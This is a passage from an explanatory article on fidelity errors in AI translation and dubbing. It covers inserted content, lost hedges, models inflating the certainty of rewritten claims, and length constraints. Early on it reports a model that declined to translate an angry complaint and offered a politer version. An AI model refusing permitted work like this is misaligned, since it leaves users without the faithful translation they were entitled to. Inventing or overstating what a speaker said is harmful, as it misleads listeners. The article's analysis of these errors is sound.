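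Anyone would notice the first kind, but the apology is odder. Asked to translate an angry complaint about a file that wouldn't open, one model replied that it did not "feel comfortable translating that particular phrase" and offered to help with a politer version. Most readers would recognise this as a chatbot's reply if they saw it on a screen, but in a cloned voice, the speaker would seem to break off and decline to translate something.

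Vasileva and Sim added the last category because existing classifications had no place for additions of only a word or two. Software has the most trouble finding these short additions, and they can do more damage than long ones. For example, adding a single country's name can turn a statement into an accusation, while adding "Certainly! Here is a possible translation" only clutters the text.

### How "its" became North Korea's

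The English source in the example describes the acceleration of "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" as a grave threat to world peace. The Dutch output refers to "het nucleaire en ballistische raketprogramma van Noord-Korea" ("North Korea's nuclear and ballistic missile programme"). The rest of the translation is accurate.

Dutch grammar did not require the model to name North Korea, since "zijn nucleaire en ballistische raketprogramma" would have kept the pronoun. The model replaced the pronoun with a guess about what it referred to. North Korea is a likely guess because the name must often appear near these words in news text.

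How serious this is depends on what the speaker said earlier. If the previous sentence named North Korea, the Dutch is slightly repetitive but adds no new claim. If the speaker was talking about Iran, the Dutch makes the speaker accuse the wrong country. The speaker might also be a diplomat who has avoided naming any country, perhaps because talks are under way. Dutch listeners would then hear a public charge against North Korea that the diplomat had deliberately not made, even if everyone in the room knew which country was meant. Vasileva and Sim observe that the insertion could be politically insensitive in some contexts. A reviewer who sees only this sentence can tell that the name is new, but needs the rest of the speech to know whether it is wrong.

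### Looking for words with no counterpart

Vasileva and Sim tried two ways of finding additions automatically. The first was a quality-estimation model, which predicts how good a translation is without a correct version to compare it with. They took an existing model, trained on about 850,000 sentence pairs, and trained it further on artificial examples of added content.

Their second detector, CheckAlign, looks for words in the translation that correspond to nothing in the source. An alignment program first links each word in the translation to the source word or words it appears to translate. The check then flags any run of unlinked words that reaches a set length. This length has to be two or three words to catch small additions, and the published results use two. A threshold of one raised too many false alarms.

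In the Dutch sentence, "raketprogramma" should link to "missile program" and "bedreiging" to "threat". "Van Noord-Korea" is two words long, so the check would flag it if both words stayed unlinked. But an aligner could reasonably link "its" to one of them, since both expressions show possession. That would leave only one unlinked word, so the check would not flag the accusation.

The results below give each detector's precision (the share of flagged translations that contained an addition) and recall (the share of additions that the detector found).

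| Test set | Segments | Segments with additions | Quality model (precision / recall) | Alignment check (precision / recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs collected by the company's research team | 955 | 239 | 0.98 / 0.54 | 0.20 / 0.34 |
| Problems reported from automatic post-editing | 44 | 22 | 1.00 / 0.36 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Artificial examples with introductory phrases | 695 | 695 | 1.00 / 0.22 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
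| Small, plausible additions | 197 | 22 | 1.00 / 0.18 | 0.22 / 0.77 |
| Public data from a 2024 translation competition | 4,901 | 54 | 0.86 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 1.00 |
| Older German–English errors | 380 | 380 | 1.00 / 0.25 | 1.00 / 0.61 |

A further 92 segments came from a customer's prototype, and 71 of them contained additions. On these, the quality model did better than the alignment check, with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.87. Combining the two, by flagging any segment that either one flagged, caught all 71 at a precision of 0.96.

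Some of the high scores mean less than they seem to. Every segment in the artificial and German–English sets contained an addition, so no detector could raise a false alarm. For the competition data, Vasileva and Sim chose segments whose quality human raters had scored either between 0 and 10 or at a perfect 100. Ordinary translations, which mostly fall in between, would be harder to sort.

The row for small additions is the most relevant to a listener, but it covers only 22 examples. The quality model found 4 of them and raised no false alarms. The alignment check found 17, but it also flagged 59 translations that the annotators had not marked as containing additions, so fewer than one in four of its flags were correct. The five additions it missed were each one word long. In one, the translation described a balcony's sea view as "una vista mozzafiato", a breathtaking view. If a hotel owner's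 cloned voice spoke that translation, listeners would hear an advertising claim that the owner never made.

Many of the false alarms came from ordinary differences between languages. For example, English "get" became the three Italian words "avranno a disposizione", and the aligner linked them badly. Others are harder to judge, such as when a writer was "keeping our fingers crossed" about a film and the Italian translation kept the idiom but added "e speriamo" ("and we hope").

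A few false alarms were useful expansions of the kind human translators make, which linguists call explicitation. Vasileva and Sim found clearer examples in output from newer models. "NSW" became "New South Wales", and "A&E" became "pronto soccorso", the Italian for an emergency department. They also approve of turning "Al's was around the corner" into "Al's shop was around the corner". This last expansion is riskier because "Al's" could equally be a bar, whereas the "NSW" in "NSW government architect" can hardly refer to anywhere else. In all three cases, the software detects only a run of words without a counterpart, which doesn't show whether those words spell out what the speaker meant or are made up.

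### How often language models add content

*Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Tianjin University and Alibaba, tested 17 language models on translations from English into 11 languages. Most had hallucination rates between 33% and nearly 58%, and one reached 84%. These benchmark rates don't show how often the models hallucinate in everyday use, since models that hallucinated this often would be unusable for translation.

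The rates are high because the researchers kept only sentences that had already caused a failure. They had four commercial models translate 4.07 million English texts, which produced about 16 million translations. Three other models judged each translation, and professional linguists reviewed those that at least two of the three considered wrong. The linguists confirmed errors in 5,435 translations, which became the benchmark. The 17 models then translated the source texts behind these failures.

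Confirmed failures therefore made up about one in 3,000 of the original translations. This probably understates how often the models failed, because it leaves out every error the automatic judges missed. The rate was highest for texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24%, fell for medium-length texts and rose again for long ones. Short texts are a concern for speech because people often talk in fragments and a live system may have only a few words to work with.

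In their benchmark, Wu and colleagues count wrong-language output, untranslated text, repetition and invented facts as hallucinations. About 69% of GPT-4o-mini's confirmed failures were in the wrong language, which a listener would notice at once. About the same share of failures by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max were invented facts. In one example, "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" became a Chinese sentence in which the speaker bought the box on Tmall, a Chinese shopping site.

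The ranking of the models deserves some caution because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had two of the three lowest rates, also served on the panel that judged the translations. The panel agreed with the human labels on 93.68% of invented facts, so this overlap may not have affected the ranking much. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones have replaced many of them.

In *HAT*, Chatterjee, Li and colleagues (2026) released a much larger collection for training and testing detectors. Professional translators marked the exact words that were added in 350,959 samples across 38 language pairs. This could help with small additions, where a label on the whole sentence does not identify the problem.

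### Missing words that reverse a statement

Leaving words out can also produce a statement the speaker never made. In *HalOmi*, a collection of annotated translations in 18 language directions, Dale, Voita and colleagues treat omissions and hallucinations as separate kinds of error and describe both as potentially catastrophic.

Suppose the doctor in the Spanish video says "No deje de tomar las pastillas" ("Don't stop taking the tablets"). If the recogniser misses the first syllable, the transcript reads "Deje de tomar las pastillas", and in the dub patients hear the doctor tell them to stop taking the tablets. Exceptions are just as easy to lose. "Es seguro, salvo durante el embarazo" means "It's safe, except during pregnancy", and a version that ends at the comma is false for pregnant patients.

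Word alignment can also help find omissions if the software looks for source words with no counterpart in the translation. *OTTAWA* (2024) presents an aligner designed to detect both omissions and additions. But the most dangerous omissions are often tiny, and a two-word threshold like CheckAlign's would miss a lost "no". Aligning the transcript with the translation also can't reveal a word that the speech recogniser had already dropped.

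### Three errors in public posts

In January 2026 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, replied on X to the Maldivian president's good wishes for India's Republic Day. He wrote in Dhivehi, the language of the Maldives. According to NDTV's *Grok AI Mistranslates PM's Maldives Post, Inserts "Anti-India Campaigns"*, he sent greetings, promised continued cooperation and wished Maldivians prosperity and happiness.

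X's AI system, Grok, displayed a translation that described celebrations of India's 77th Independence Day in the Maldives and stated that the Maldivian government had taken part in "anti-India campaigns" and had been at the forefront of protests. Grok gave the wrong name for the holiday, replacing Republic Day with Independence Day. Most of the rest was added content, and the output was detached in Vasileva and Sim's terms, since almost nothing of the original survived except the two countries and the number 77. The text also mentioned a "Sukuriya government", which probably comes from "shukuriyya", the Dhivehi for "thank you". If so, Grok turned Modi's thanks into the name of the government that the translation had him accuse.

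Dhivehi has few speakers and so relatively little text to train on. Bansal, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, tested commercial systems on 36 languages, not including Dhivehi. Some scored so badly when translating from English into languages such as Dinka that the researchers took the scores as a sign of hallucination in the language models. Translation into English generally went much better, but it can still go wrong, as it did with Modi's post.

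In July 2025, Siddaramaiah, chief minister of the Indian state of Karnataka, posted a message in Kannada on Facebook and Instagram mourning the actress B. Saroja Devi. Meta's automatic English translation attributed the death to Siddaramaiah himself, stating that he had "passed away", according to a BBC article republished in Capital Business as *Meta apologises after auto-translated post declares India minister 'dead'*.

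Chief Minister Siddaramaiah complained that faulty translation was especially dangerous in official communication, and the state government asked Meta to suspend automatic translation of Kannada until it became reliable. The Week's *Meta apologises for inaccurate Kannada translation claims to have fixed issue* quotes the company's apology of July 17 and its assurance that the problem was fixed. When the BBC looked at the post the next day, the English translation no longer said that Siddaramaiah had died, but it said that the late actress, "who passed away yesterday", had paid "his last respects", when it was Siddaramaiah who had paid them.

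In the oldest of the three incidents, in October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian builder working in the West Bank after Facebook mistranslated his post. He had shared a picture of himself beside a bulldozer, with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook translated it as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English. Attackers had used bulldozers before. No Arabic-speaking officer read the caption before the arrest, and police questioned the man for several hours before they discovered the mistake. This account comes from *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), a blog post by a professional interpreter written nine years after the event.

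Here the system replaced the caption's meaning with a different one. The output was about as long as the caption, so a check for unmatched words might well have missed the error. The accompanying picture of a bulldozer also made the error more convincing to the police.

All three incidents involved written posts. They show how a translation component can change a person's words, but they provide no evidence about recognition errors, tone of voice, or how often dubs go wrong. In each case, someone could check the translation by reading the original post. Someone who doubts a dub has to find the original audio track, if the platform offers one, and a person who understands it.

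The same blog also describes a case involving speech. In December 2018, a Pennsylvania state trooper and a Spanish-speaking driver passed a phone back and forth, recording what they wanted Google Translate to say. Some of the driver's long answers produced no translation, and another came out as a string of words about a bear, a girl and a suitcase. The trooper still used the app to get what he took for consent to a search. A court threw out the evidence, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2021.

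### Complaints about invented meanings on X

X began translating posts automatically for Japanese users in late March 2026, again with Grok. Readers had previously pressed a button to see a translation, which reminded them that a machine had produced it. After the change, the translation appeared without that step, and many readers could mistake it for the author's own wording.

On July 1 the novelist Yuu Kamiya, who speaks Japanese and Brazilian Portuguese, complained that the feature "arbitrarily paraphrases and displays things that were never written". The post drew around 84,000 likes, according to Unseen Japan's *Japanese Social Media Auto-Translation*. Clumsy wording bothered Kamiya less than invented meaning, which can start an argument between people who each believe they have read what the other wrote.

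Other users collected examples of wrong names. On the North American account of the game *Fate/Grand Order*, the translation replaced the title of the visual novel *Witch on the Holy Night* with that of an unrelated series, *Puella Magi Madoka Magica*. The surname Takaichi sometimes appeared as "Takai". Like the complaints about YouTube's dubs, these reports come from people who could compare the two versions, but they cannot show how common the errors are.

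Unseen Japan also notes that Japanese speakers often leave out the subject of a sentence when the context makes it clear, which makes it easy for a translation to attribute an action to the wrong person. A post might amount to "Finally did it", and an English translation usually has to supply "I", "she" or "they". If the system wrongly supplies "I", a writer celebrating a friend's exam result appears to claim the success, and a writer commenting on a crime in the news appears to confess to it.

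## Hedges and the strength of a claim

A translation can keep every fact and name the right people but still misreport how sure the speaker was, for example by translating a doctor's "podría" ("might") as "will".

### Words that weaken or strengthen a claim

Unlike hedges, boosters such as "definitely" strengthen a claim. Reported speech attributes a claim to someone else. A doctor who says "According to the manufacturer, it's safe" vouches only that the manufacturer said so. Evidential markers, such as the Turkish past-tense endings, show how the speaker came to know something.

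| Kind | English | Spanish or Turkish | Effect of losing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal verb | might, could, may | podría, puede | A possibility becomes a fact |
| Adverb | perhaps, probably | quizá, probablemente | A guess sounds like knowledge |
| Opinion phrase | I think, I suspect | creo que, sospecho que | A personal view sounds like the accepted one |
| Verb of appearance | seems, appears | parece | An impression becomes a finding |
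| Reported speech | according to, reportedly | según, al parecer | The speaker takes on someone else's claim |
| Evidential ending | (none) | Turkish "-miş" | Hearsay sounds like first-hand knowledge |
| Booster | definitely, clearly | sin duda, claramente | A firm claim sounds ordinary |

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) traces the study of hedges to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that many concepts have vague boundaries and that hedges make them more or less fuzzy. Later work treated hedging as a way for speakers to adjust their commitment to a statement.

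People also hedge for reasons other than doubt. One example in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) is "You might have misunderstood this paragraph", which can be a polite way of telling someone that they did. A translation that drops "might" makes the speaker sound ruder as well as more certain. Hedging also protects speakers, since a person who says "I am sure that the deadline is tomorrow" will get more of the blame than one who hedged if the deadline was today.

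Software can search for hedges and boosters from a list, but it also has to check the surrounding words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses such lists, and its matching rules ignore a marker just after "not", because "not clearly" doesn't express confidence.

### Why translation loses hedges

Modal verbs rarely match one to one between languages. A translator putting the German sentence "Das kann einigen Patienten helfen" into English has to choose between "This may help some patients", which leaves open whether the treatment works, and "This can help some patients", which suggests that it is known to work.

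*Lost in Machine Translation* (2019) looked at pairs of English sentences that differed slightly but received the same German machine translation. In 16 pairs, the lost difference was a modal verb. In one of these, the first sentence said that prospects for the year "could" be better and the second said "might", a difference whose loss does little harm. A translator can express these distinctions in German, so the paper proposed choosing the translation that would best let a reader work out the original.

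Some hedges are expressed by the form of a verb rather than by a separate word. If a parent asks why a child has a fever, a Spanish doctor may answer "Será un virus", using the future tense to mean "It's probably a virus". A system that translates this literally produces "It will be a virus", which is odd English, and one that then tidies up the English may produce "It's a virus", which states the doctor's guess as fact. Similarly, a Spanish-language news report may use the conditional, "El ministro habría dimitido", to mean that the minister has reportedly resigned. The literal translation, "The minister would have resigned", wrongly implies that the minister didn't resign.

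Turkish verb endings can make a translator add information when translating into Turkish, and their meaning is easily lost when translating from Turkish into English. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) gives the example "Ahmet Ali'yi gördü" ("Ahmet saw Ali"), which the speaker vouches for. "Ahmet Ali'yi görmüş" marks the claim as hearsay or inference, but its natural translation is also "Ahmet saw Ali". The English needs an extra word such as "apparently" to show that the second speaker isn't vouching for the claim, and a check for added content might flag that word as an invention.

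Even when the target language has an equivalent for a hedge, a reader can't tell from the translation alone that the hedge was dropped. *ACES* (2022), a collection of tests for software that scores translations, includes a German sentence with "könnte" ("could"). The correct English version ends "this freedom could end" and the wrong one ends "this freedom will end". Both are good English, and nine of their ten words are the same, so a score based on matching words would give the wrong version nearly full marks.

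Copying hedges one for one can also misrepresent the strength of a claim. *Navigating the Grey Area* (2023), a study of hedges and boosters in English, cautions that expressions of uncertainty vary considerably across cultures. A phrase that sounds mildly cautious in one language may sound evasive in another, so a translator has to convey the strength it has for speakers of the original language.

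### One sentence at different strengths

The English versions below of "Creo que esto podría ayudar a algunos pacientes" all keep the limit to "some patients" and vary the certainty.

| English rendering | What the doctor appears to claim | Compared with the Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| "I think this might help some patients" | In the doctor's opinion, a benefit is possible | Same strength |
| "Perhaps this will help some patients" | A benefit is possible | About the same, though less personal |
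| "I think this will help some patients" | The doctor expects a benefit | Stronger |
| "This can help some patients" | The treatment is known to work in some cases | Stronger |
| "Studies suggest this helps some patients" | Research points to a benefit | Still hedged, but cites evidence the doctor never mentioned |
| "This helps some patients" | The benefit is a fact | Much stronger |
| "This definitely helps some patients" | The benefit is beyond doubt | Strongest |

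The second version contains "will" but is still fairly faithful, because "perhaps" expresses similar uncertainty to "might". The fifth is wrong even though it contains a hedge. A check for only the word "might" would misjudge the second version, and a check for any hedge would misjudge the fifth. Software has to compare the strength of whole sentences, which researchers have recently tried to measure.

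### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked how often language models change the certainty of a text when they rewrite it. They call this certainty distortion when the rewrite was meant to preserve the meaning. In one example, a radiologist wrote that the outline of the heart "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper end of the normal range. A model rewrote this as "The heart is a normal size."

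Let c be a score from 0 to 1 for how certain a text sounds. The change in certainty is then

δ = c(output) − c(source)

If the source, "I think this might help", scored 0.3 and the output, "This will help", scored 0.9, δ would be +0.6. δ is positive when the output sounds more certain than the source, negative when it sounds less certain, and zero when there is no change. The certainty distortion of a set of texts is the share for which δ is not zero.

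c is difficult to find. Belem and colleagues tried existing software that scores one text at a time, but it gave almost every confident text a near-perfect score. A sentence saying that findings "suggested" something scored 0.997 for certainty, and a version saying that they "strongly support" it scored 0.999. The researchers therefore had a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare the two texts directly.

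This judge saw the texts labelled "Text A" and "Text B", without knowing which was the original. It explained its reasoning, then judged which text presented its main finding more confidently, choosing one of five answers from "Clearly A" to "Clearly B". Because models can favour a text for its position, the judge made each comparison twice, with the order swapped. If it picked the same text both times but with different strength, the researchers kept the weaker answer. If it picked different texts, they counted a tie. The final scores run from −2 (the original is clearly more certain) to +2 (the rewrite is clearly more certain).

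Suppose a model rewrites ten sentences from a medical talk. The judge's answers here are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Original | Rewrite | More certain text, in each order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| This might help some patients. | This could help some patients. | Neither; neither | 0 |
| I think the dose is too low. | The dose is too low. | Rewrite, clearly; rewrite, slightly | +1 |
| The results suggest a benefit. | The results show a benefit. | Rewrite, slightly; rewrite, slightly | +1 |
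| It may cause headaches. | It causes headaches. | Rewrite, clearly; rewrite, clearly | +2 |
| The side effects are probably mild. | The side effects are usually mild. | Original, slightly; rewrite, slightly | 0 |
| The trial included 200 people. | Two hundred people took part in the trial. | Neither; neither | 0 |
| It interacts with alcohol. | It can interact with alcohol. | Original, slightly; original, slightly | −1 |
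| It doesn't cure the disease. | It doesn't seem to cure the disease. | Original, clearly; original, slightly | −1 |
| According to one study, it works within an hour. | It works within an hour. | Rewrite, clearly; rewrite, clearly | +2 |
| We don't know why it works. | We have no explanation for why it works. | Neither; neither | 0 |

Six of the ten scores are not zero, so certainty distortion is 60%. Four rewrites became more certain (40%) and two less certain (20%), a ratio of 2 to 1. Another model might make three sentences more certain and three less certain. Its ratio would be 1 to 1, with no overall bias, but its distortion would still be 60%, and the audience would get the wrong impression from six sentences.

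The measure counts slight and large shifts equally and gives one verdict for the whole text. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for clinical text, instead pairs each uncertain phrase with the diagnosis it applies to and checks whether each pair is preserved. This matters for a sentence such as "probably pneumonia, possibly a tumour", where a rewrite could keep the first hedge and lose the second.

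### Can a model judge certainty?

To test the judge, Belem and colleagues compared its judgments with people's on 240 pairs of texts. They recruited 138 adults in the United States and excluded nine who failed quality checks. The remaining 129 each compared the texts in 20 pairs.

People often disagreed about how much doubt a sentence expressed. Their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The correlation between one person's answers and the average of the others' was 0.34 on average, against 0.47 for the judge. So the judge tracks the average listener better than a typical individual does, but neither correlation is high. The disagreement among listeners limits how precisely any measure can predict their impressions.

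An earlier version of the judge detected the change in 99 of 100 sentences that the researchers had deliberately made less certain and 91 of 100 that they had made more certain. But in 100 pairs written to be equally certain, it labeled nine rewrites as more certain and four as less certain. Some of those pairs may have differed slightly, since human annotators also found them hard to judge. Even so, the judge's errors could account for most of a measured distortion rate of about 10%, but not most of a 50% rate.

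### What the models did

The main experiment used 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they contained a marker of uncertainty. Five models paraphrased the scientific sentences and rewrote them as if for *The New York Times*. They also paraphrased the X-ray sentences and simplified them for patients. The table shows the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed.

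| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | X-ray, paraphrased | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 (8B) | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it. GPT-5.4-nano and Llama raised and lowered certainty about equally often on the scientific sentences, and Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it on the X-ray reports.

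A hedged sentence has more room to gain certainty than a confident one, so some strengthening is unsurprising. To allow for this, Belem and colleagues compared equal numbers of low-certainty and high-certainty sentences. On the scientific texts, every model except GPT-5.4-nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the low-certainty sentences but weakened only 20% to 50% of the high-certainty ones.

For every model, rewriting the scientific texts as news distorted certainty the most. Claude and Gemini adopted the phrases of science journalism, such as "Scientists have discovered", and dropped the hedges. Human journalists do this too, but when the same judge compared the scientific sentences with real news versions, certainty had changed in only 23.9% of them. The comparison is loose, because the journalists may have had more context and different aims.

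The lower rates for X-ray reports are harder to interpret. Belem and colleagues suggest that a model may replace a general scientific claim with familiar wording from its training data, which it can't do as easily for one patient's lungs. However, the researchers also told the models to avoid copying phrases from the original in the scientific paraphrases, but not for the X-ray sentences. That instruction could have led the models to replace or drop hedges such as "may".

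The models changed the certainty of claims less often in whole documents than in single sentences. In paraphrases and summaries of 500 academic abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and for full X-ray reports the figure was 2% to 5%. When they changed a claim from an abstract, they were 3 to 11 times as likely to strengthen it as to weaken it. People have not checked the document-level measure as thoroughly, but these lower rates may be more relevant to dubbing, because a dubbing system usually has a whole talk to translate.

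### Repetition, model size and instructions

A cascade can reword a sentence more than once, for example by translating it and then shortening the translation to fit the available time. Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times. Most of the change in the scientific sentences came in the first round. In the X-ray sentences the errors accumulated, and the share that Claude Haiku had made more certain rose from 20% after one round to 40% after five. The share that became less certain stayed below 15% for every model except Llama, so the extra rounds did not offset the shift toward certainty.

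Using a larger model did not reliably reduce distortion. In news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8% with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7% with Claude Opus 4.7, but it was slightly higher with the full GPT-5.4 than with its smallest version. On the X-ray paraphrases, size made no consistent difference.

Language models usually pick each word with some randomness. When the researchers turned this off, a model always chose the most likely next word, which often led to the more confident wording. Distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly towards greater certainty.

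Adding instructions to keep the meaning, invent nothing and preserve the degree of certainty helped only partly. Together, the instructions reduced average distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. They also brought increases and decreases in certainty roughly into balance, so the average change hides the fact that about four in ten rewrites still had the wrong strength.

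Nobody has established why the models do this. Belem and colleagues tested whether a model strengthens claims it agrees with, and found no meaningful link. They also suggest that training may reward answers that sound decisive.

### From rewriting to translation

The study covers only rewriting from English into English, so its percentages are not error rates for translation. But both tasks produce a new sentence that should mean the same as the old one, and many translation systems now use the same general kind of language model. It's reasonable to suspect that translation systems also tend to strengthen claims, and to test them for it.

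The rates could be higher or lower in translation. A paraphraser has to move away from the original wording, but a translator can use the standard equivalent every time, such as "might" for "podría", which should protect many hedges. However, translators also have to handle hedges carried by the form of a verb, as in "Será un virus" or a Turkish verb ending, which paraphrasers don't.

*Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (Comstock, Sharma and Belov, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It compares Russian texts with English versions by human translators and by Google Translate. The texts are the Russian president's press conferences at international summits between 2000 and 2015, and three novels by Dostoevsky, Lermontov and Pushkin. The study counts how many different positive, negative and epistemic words each version uses. Epistemic words, such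 as "probably" and "think", concern knowledge and belief.

Google Translate used a narrower range of epistemic words and repeated them more often. Human translators used a slightly wider range than the Russian originals, apparently because they chose synonyms to suit each context. The difference between human and machine translation was statistically significant for epistemic words in the combined data from the novels.

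A narrower vocabulary can blur degrees of doubt without removing any hedges. Suppose a Russian speaker says "наверное" ("probably") about one forecast and "возможно" ("possibly") about another. If both become "maybe" in English, listeners can't tell which forecast the speaker thought more likely.

Comstock and colleagues counted words across whole texts rather than following individual sentences, so they can't say how often this happened, or whether the claims became stronger or weaker on balance. A wide vocabulary doesn't prove accuracy, since a translator can choose an elegant synonym that is too strong or too weak. Their finding supports the idea that machine translation flattens expressions of certainty, but it does not confirm the upward bias that Belem and colleagues found in English.

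### How hedges change the way people judge a speaker

Hedges also affect what listeners think of the speaker. The best-known evidence comes from *The Power of Language* (Conley, O'Barr and Lind, 1978), which drew on more than 150 hours of recordings from criminal trials in North Carolina. Some witnesses used many hedges, hesitations and polite forms, and made statements with the rising tone of a question. The researchers called this style "powerless" because it was most common among people with low social status. A witness using this style, when asked how long an ambulance took to come, said, "Oh, it seems like it was about, uh, twenty minutes." In the "powerful" version, the answer was "Twenty minutes."

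Actors recorded testimony containing the same facts in both styles, once with a woman as the witness and once with a man. Ninety-six students each heard one recording and rated the witness from −5 to +5. The woman's average rating for truthfulness was 3.70 in the powerful style and 1.88 in the powerless one. The man's rating for competence fell from 2.44 to 0.18.

Hedges alone may not have caused these differences. The woman's powerless recording had more hedges than the other version (22 to 2), but also more hesitations (73 to 13) and more intensifiers such as "very" and "definitely" (35 to 0). Conley and colleagues included intensifiers in the powerless style because a witness who overuses them may seem less believable when speaking without them. An intensifier can therefore strengthen a claim but weaken the speaker's credibility. A later experiment, *The Effects of Hedges and Hesitations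 On Impression Formation* (1987), focused on hedges and hesitations in a simulated trial. Speakers who used few of them were rated the most authoritative and attractive.

Interpreters can move a witness from one style to the other. In *The Bilingual Courtroom*, Berk-Seligson analysed 114 hours of recordings from American courts and found that interpreters added features of the powerless style to testimony, mostly without realising it. Tang (2023), in *How the Speech Style of Court Interpreters Impacts Citizen Judges' Perceptions*, summarises experiments in which hedges in the interpretation lowered mock jurors' opinion of the witness. Jurors thought better of a witness whose interpreter sounded polite, even though politeness is also a feature of the powerless style.

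In *How faithfully do court interpreters render the style*, Hale examined real Spanish–English proceedings. According to Tang, Hale found that interpreters tended to leave out seemingly trivial features of a witness's style and to add hesitations of their own. The jury could then mistake the interpreter's uncertainty about wording for the witness's uncertainty about what happened.

Such changes may affect verdicts. In *Well…ah…*, Hosch, Mendoza and colleagues (2000) had Hispanic jurors hear a prosecution witness testify either in English or in Spanish through an interpreter. Interpretation by itself made no difference to the verdicts. But among jurors who heard the interpreted testimony, 47% convicted when the witness did not hedge or hesitate, compared with 34% when he did. The effect depended on whether the juror's stronger language was English or Spanish, so the gap may not hold for other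 juries.

In Taiwan, Tang played recordings of a mock trial to two groups of volunteers and varied only the interpreter's style. The group that heard a hesitant, hedging interpreter found the defendant less trustworthy on average and recommended a longer sentence. Neither group could check the original, but both were generally satisfied with the interpreter. Those who heard the fluent version praised its neutrality, and those who heard the hesitant one thought it conveyed the defendant's emotions faithfully.

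A dub that drops "creo que" ("I think") and "podría" ("could") may mislead the audience by overstating what the doctor knows about the treatment and making the doctor seem more competent than in the original. The doctor has little reason to complain about seeming more competent. Added hedges understate what the speaker knows and can make a confident expert seem unsure.

Human interpreters also lose hedges, especially when they have to work quickly. In *Specialised Experts in Court*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 50 professional Mandarin–English interpreters work on a simulated drug trial by video link or audio alone. The researchers scored how well the interpreters kept hedges, hesitations and other features of manner. For example, if a defendant said "我觉得" ("I think"), an interpreter got full marks only for an equally tentative English phrase. Interpreters who waited for the speaker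 to finish scored higher than those who interpreted while the speaker was still talking, some of whom said they knew they should keep these features but had no time to.

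## Fitting the translation into the speaker's time

Software works faster than an interpreter but can also run short of time. A dub has to fill roughly the same interval as the original speech, so a system may shorten or pad a translation that was already accurate. A live system has to start speaking before the sentence is over, so it may have to guess words the speaker hasn't said yet.

### One sentence and ten syllables

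Languages need different numbers of syllables to say the same thing, and their speakers talk at different rates. *HOMURA* (Cui, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses average rates of 7.82 syllables a second for Spanish and 6.19 for English. The doctor's "Creo que esto podría ayudar a algunos pacientes" has 18 syllables and would take 2.3 seconds at the Spanish rate. The English translation, "I think this might help some patients", has 8 and would take 1.3 seconds at the English rate, which leaves a second of silence, or room for padding such as "really".

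In the other direction, the speaker's time is too short for the translation. Suppose an English-speaking doctor takes 1.3 seconds to say "I think this might help some patients" and the system has to dub it into Spanish. A Spanish speaker can say about ten syllables in that time.

| Spanish version | Syllables | Time over the slot | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creo que esto podría ayudar a algunos pacientes | 18 | 78% | Nothing |
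| Esto podría ayudar a algunos pacientes | 15 | 48% | "I think" |
| Quizá ayude a algunos pacientes ("Perhaps it helps some patients") | 12 | 19% | "I think", but it still sounds unsure |
| Ayuda a algunos pacientes ("It helps some patients") | 10 | None | Both hedges |

These counts treat every written syllable separately. Spanish speakers run some neighbouring vowels together, so the real overruns would be a little smaller.

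Cutting "Creo que" saves only three syllables, though it is tempting because it leaves everything about the treatment in place. A system that keeps cutting until the sentence fits will state the doctor's guess as a fact. If the dub can run slightly over, "Quizá ayude a algunos pacientes" is the best compromise.

### How dubbing systems control length

Amazon's system, described in *From Speech-to-Speech Translation to Automatic Dubbing* (Federico, Enyedi and colleagues, 2020), learned to control the length of its translations from labelled examples. The researchers put a "short", "normal" or "long" label in front of each English training sentence, based on the Italian translation's character count relative to the English. After training, the model's Italian translations averaged 97% of the English length when given the "short" label.

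The system then divided the Italian to match the pauses in the English. It looked for places where each piece would last about as long as its English counterpart and where an Italian speaker might pause. Finally, it stretched or compressed the synthetic speech to fit.

Five Italian listeners, the intended audience, rated the timed version about 11 points lower for naturalness on a 100-point scale than a version without these timing steps. They complained that the speech was too fast, too slow or uneven. Nine non-Italian listeners noticed no significant difference. The researchers had told everyone to ignore the content, so the test did not measure fidelity.

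A year later, *Machine Translation Verbosity Control for Automatic Dubbing* (2021) aimed for translations within 10% of the original's character count, on the grounds that synthetic speech can adjust for the remaining difference without listeners noticing. Newer systems estimate spoken time more directly. *Length Aware Speech Translation for Video Dubbing* (2025) describes a model that writes several versions of different lengths, predicts how long each would take to say, and picks the one closest to the original. Given the four Spanish versions above, it would pick "Ayuda a algunos pacientes" unless its quality rules excluded that version.

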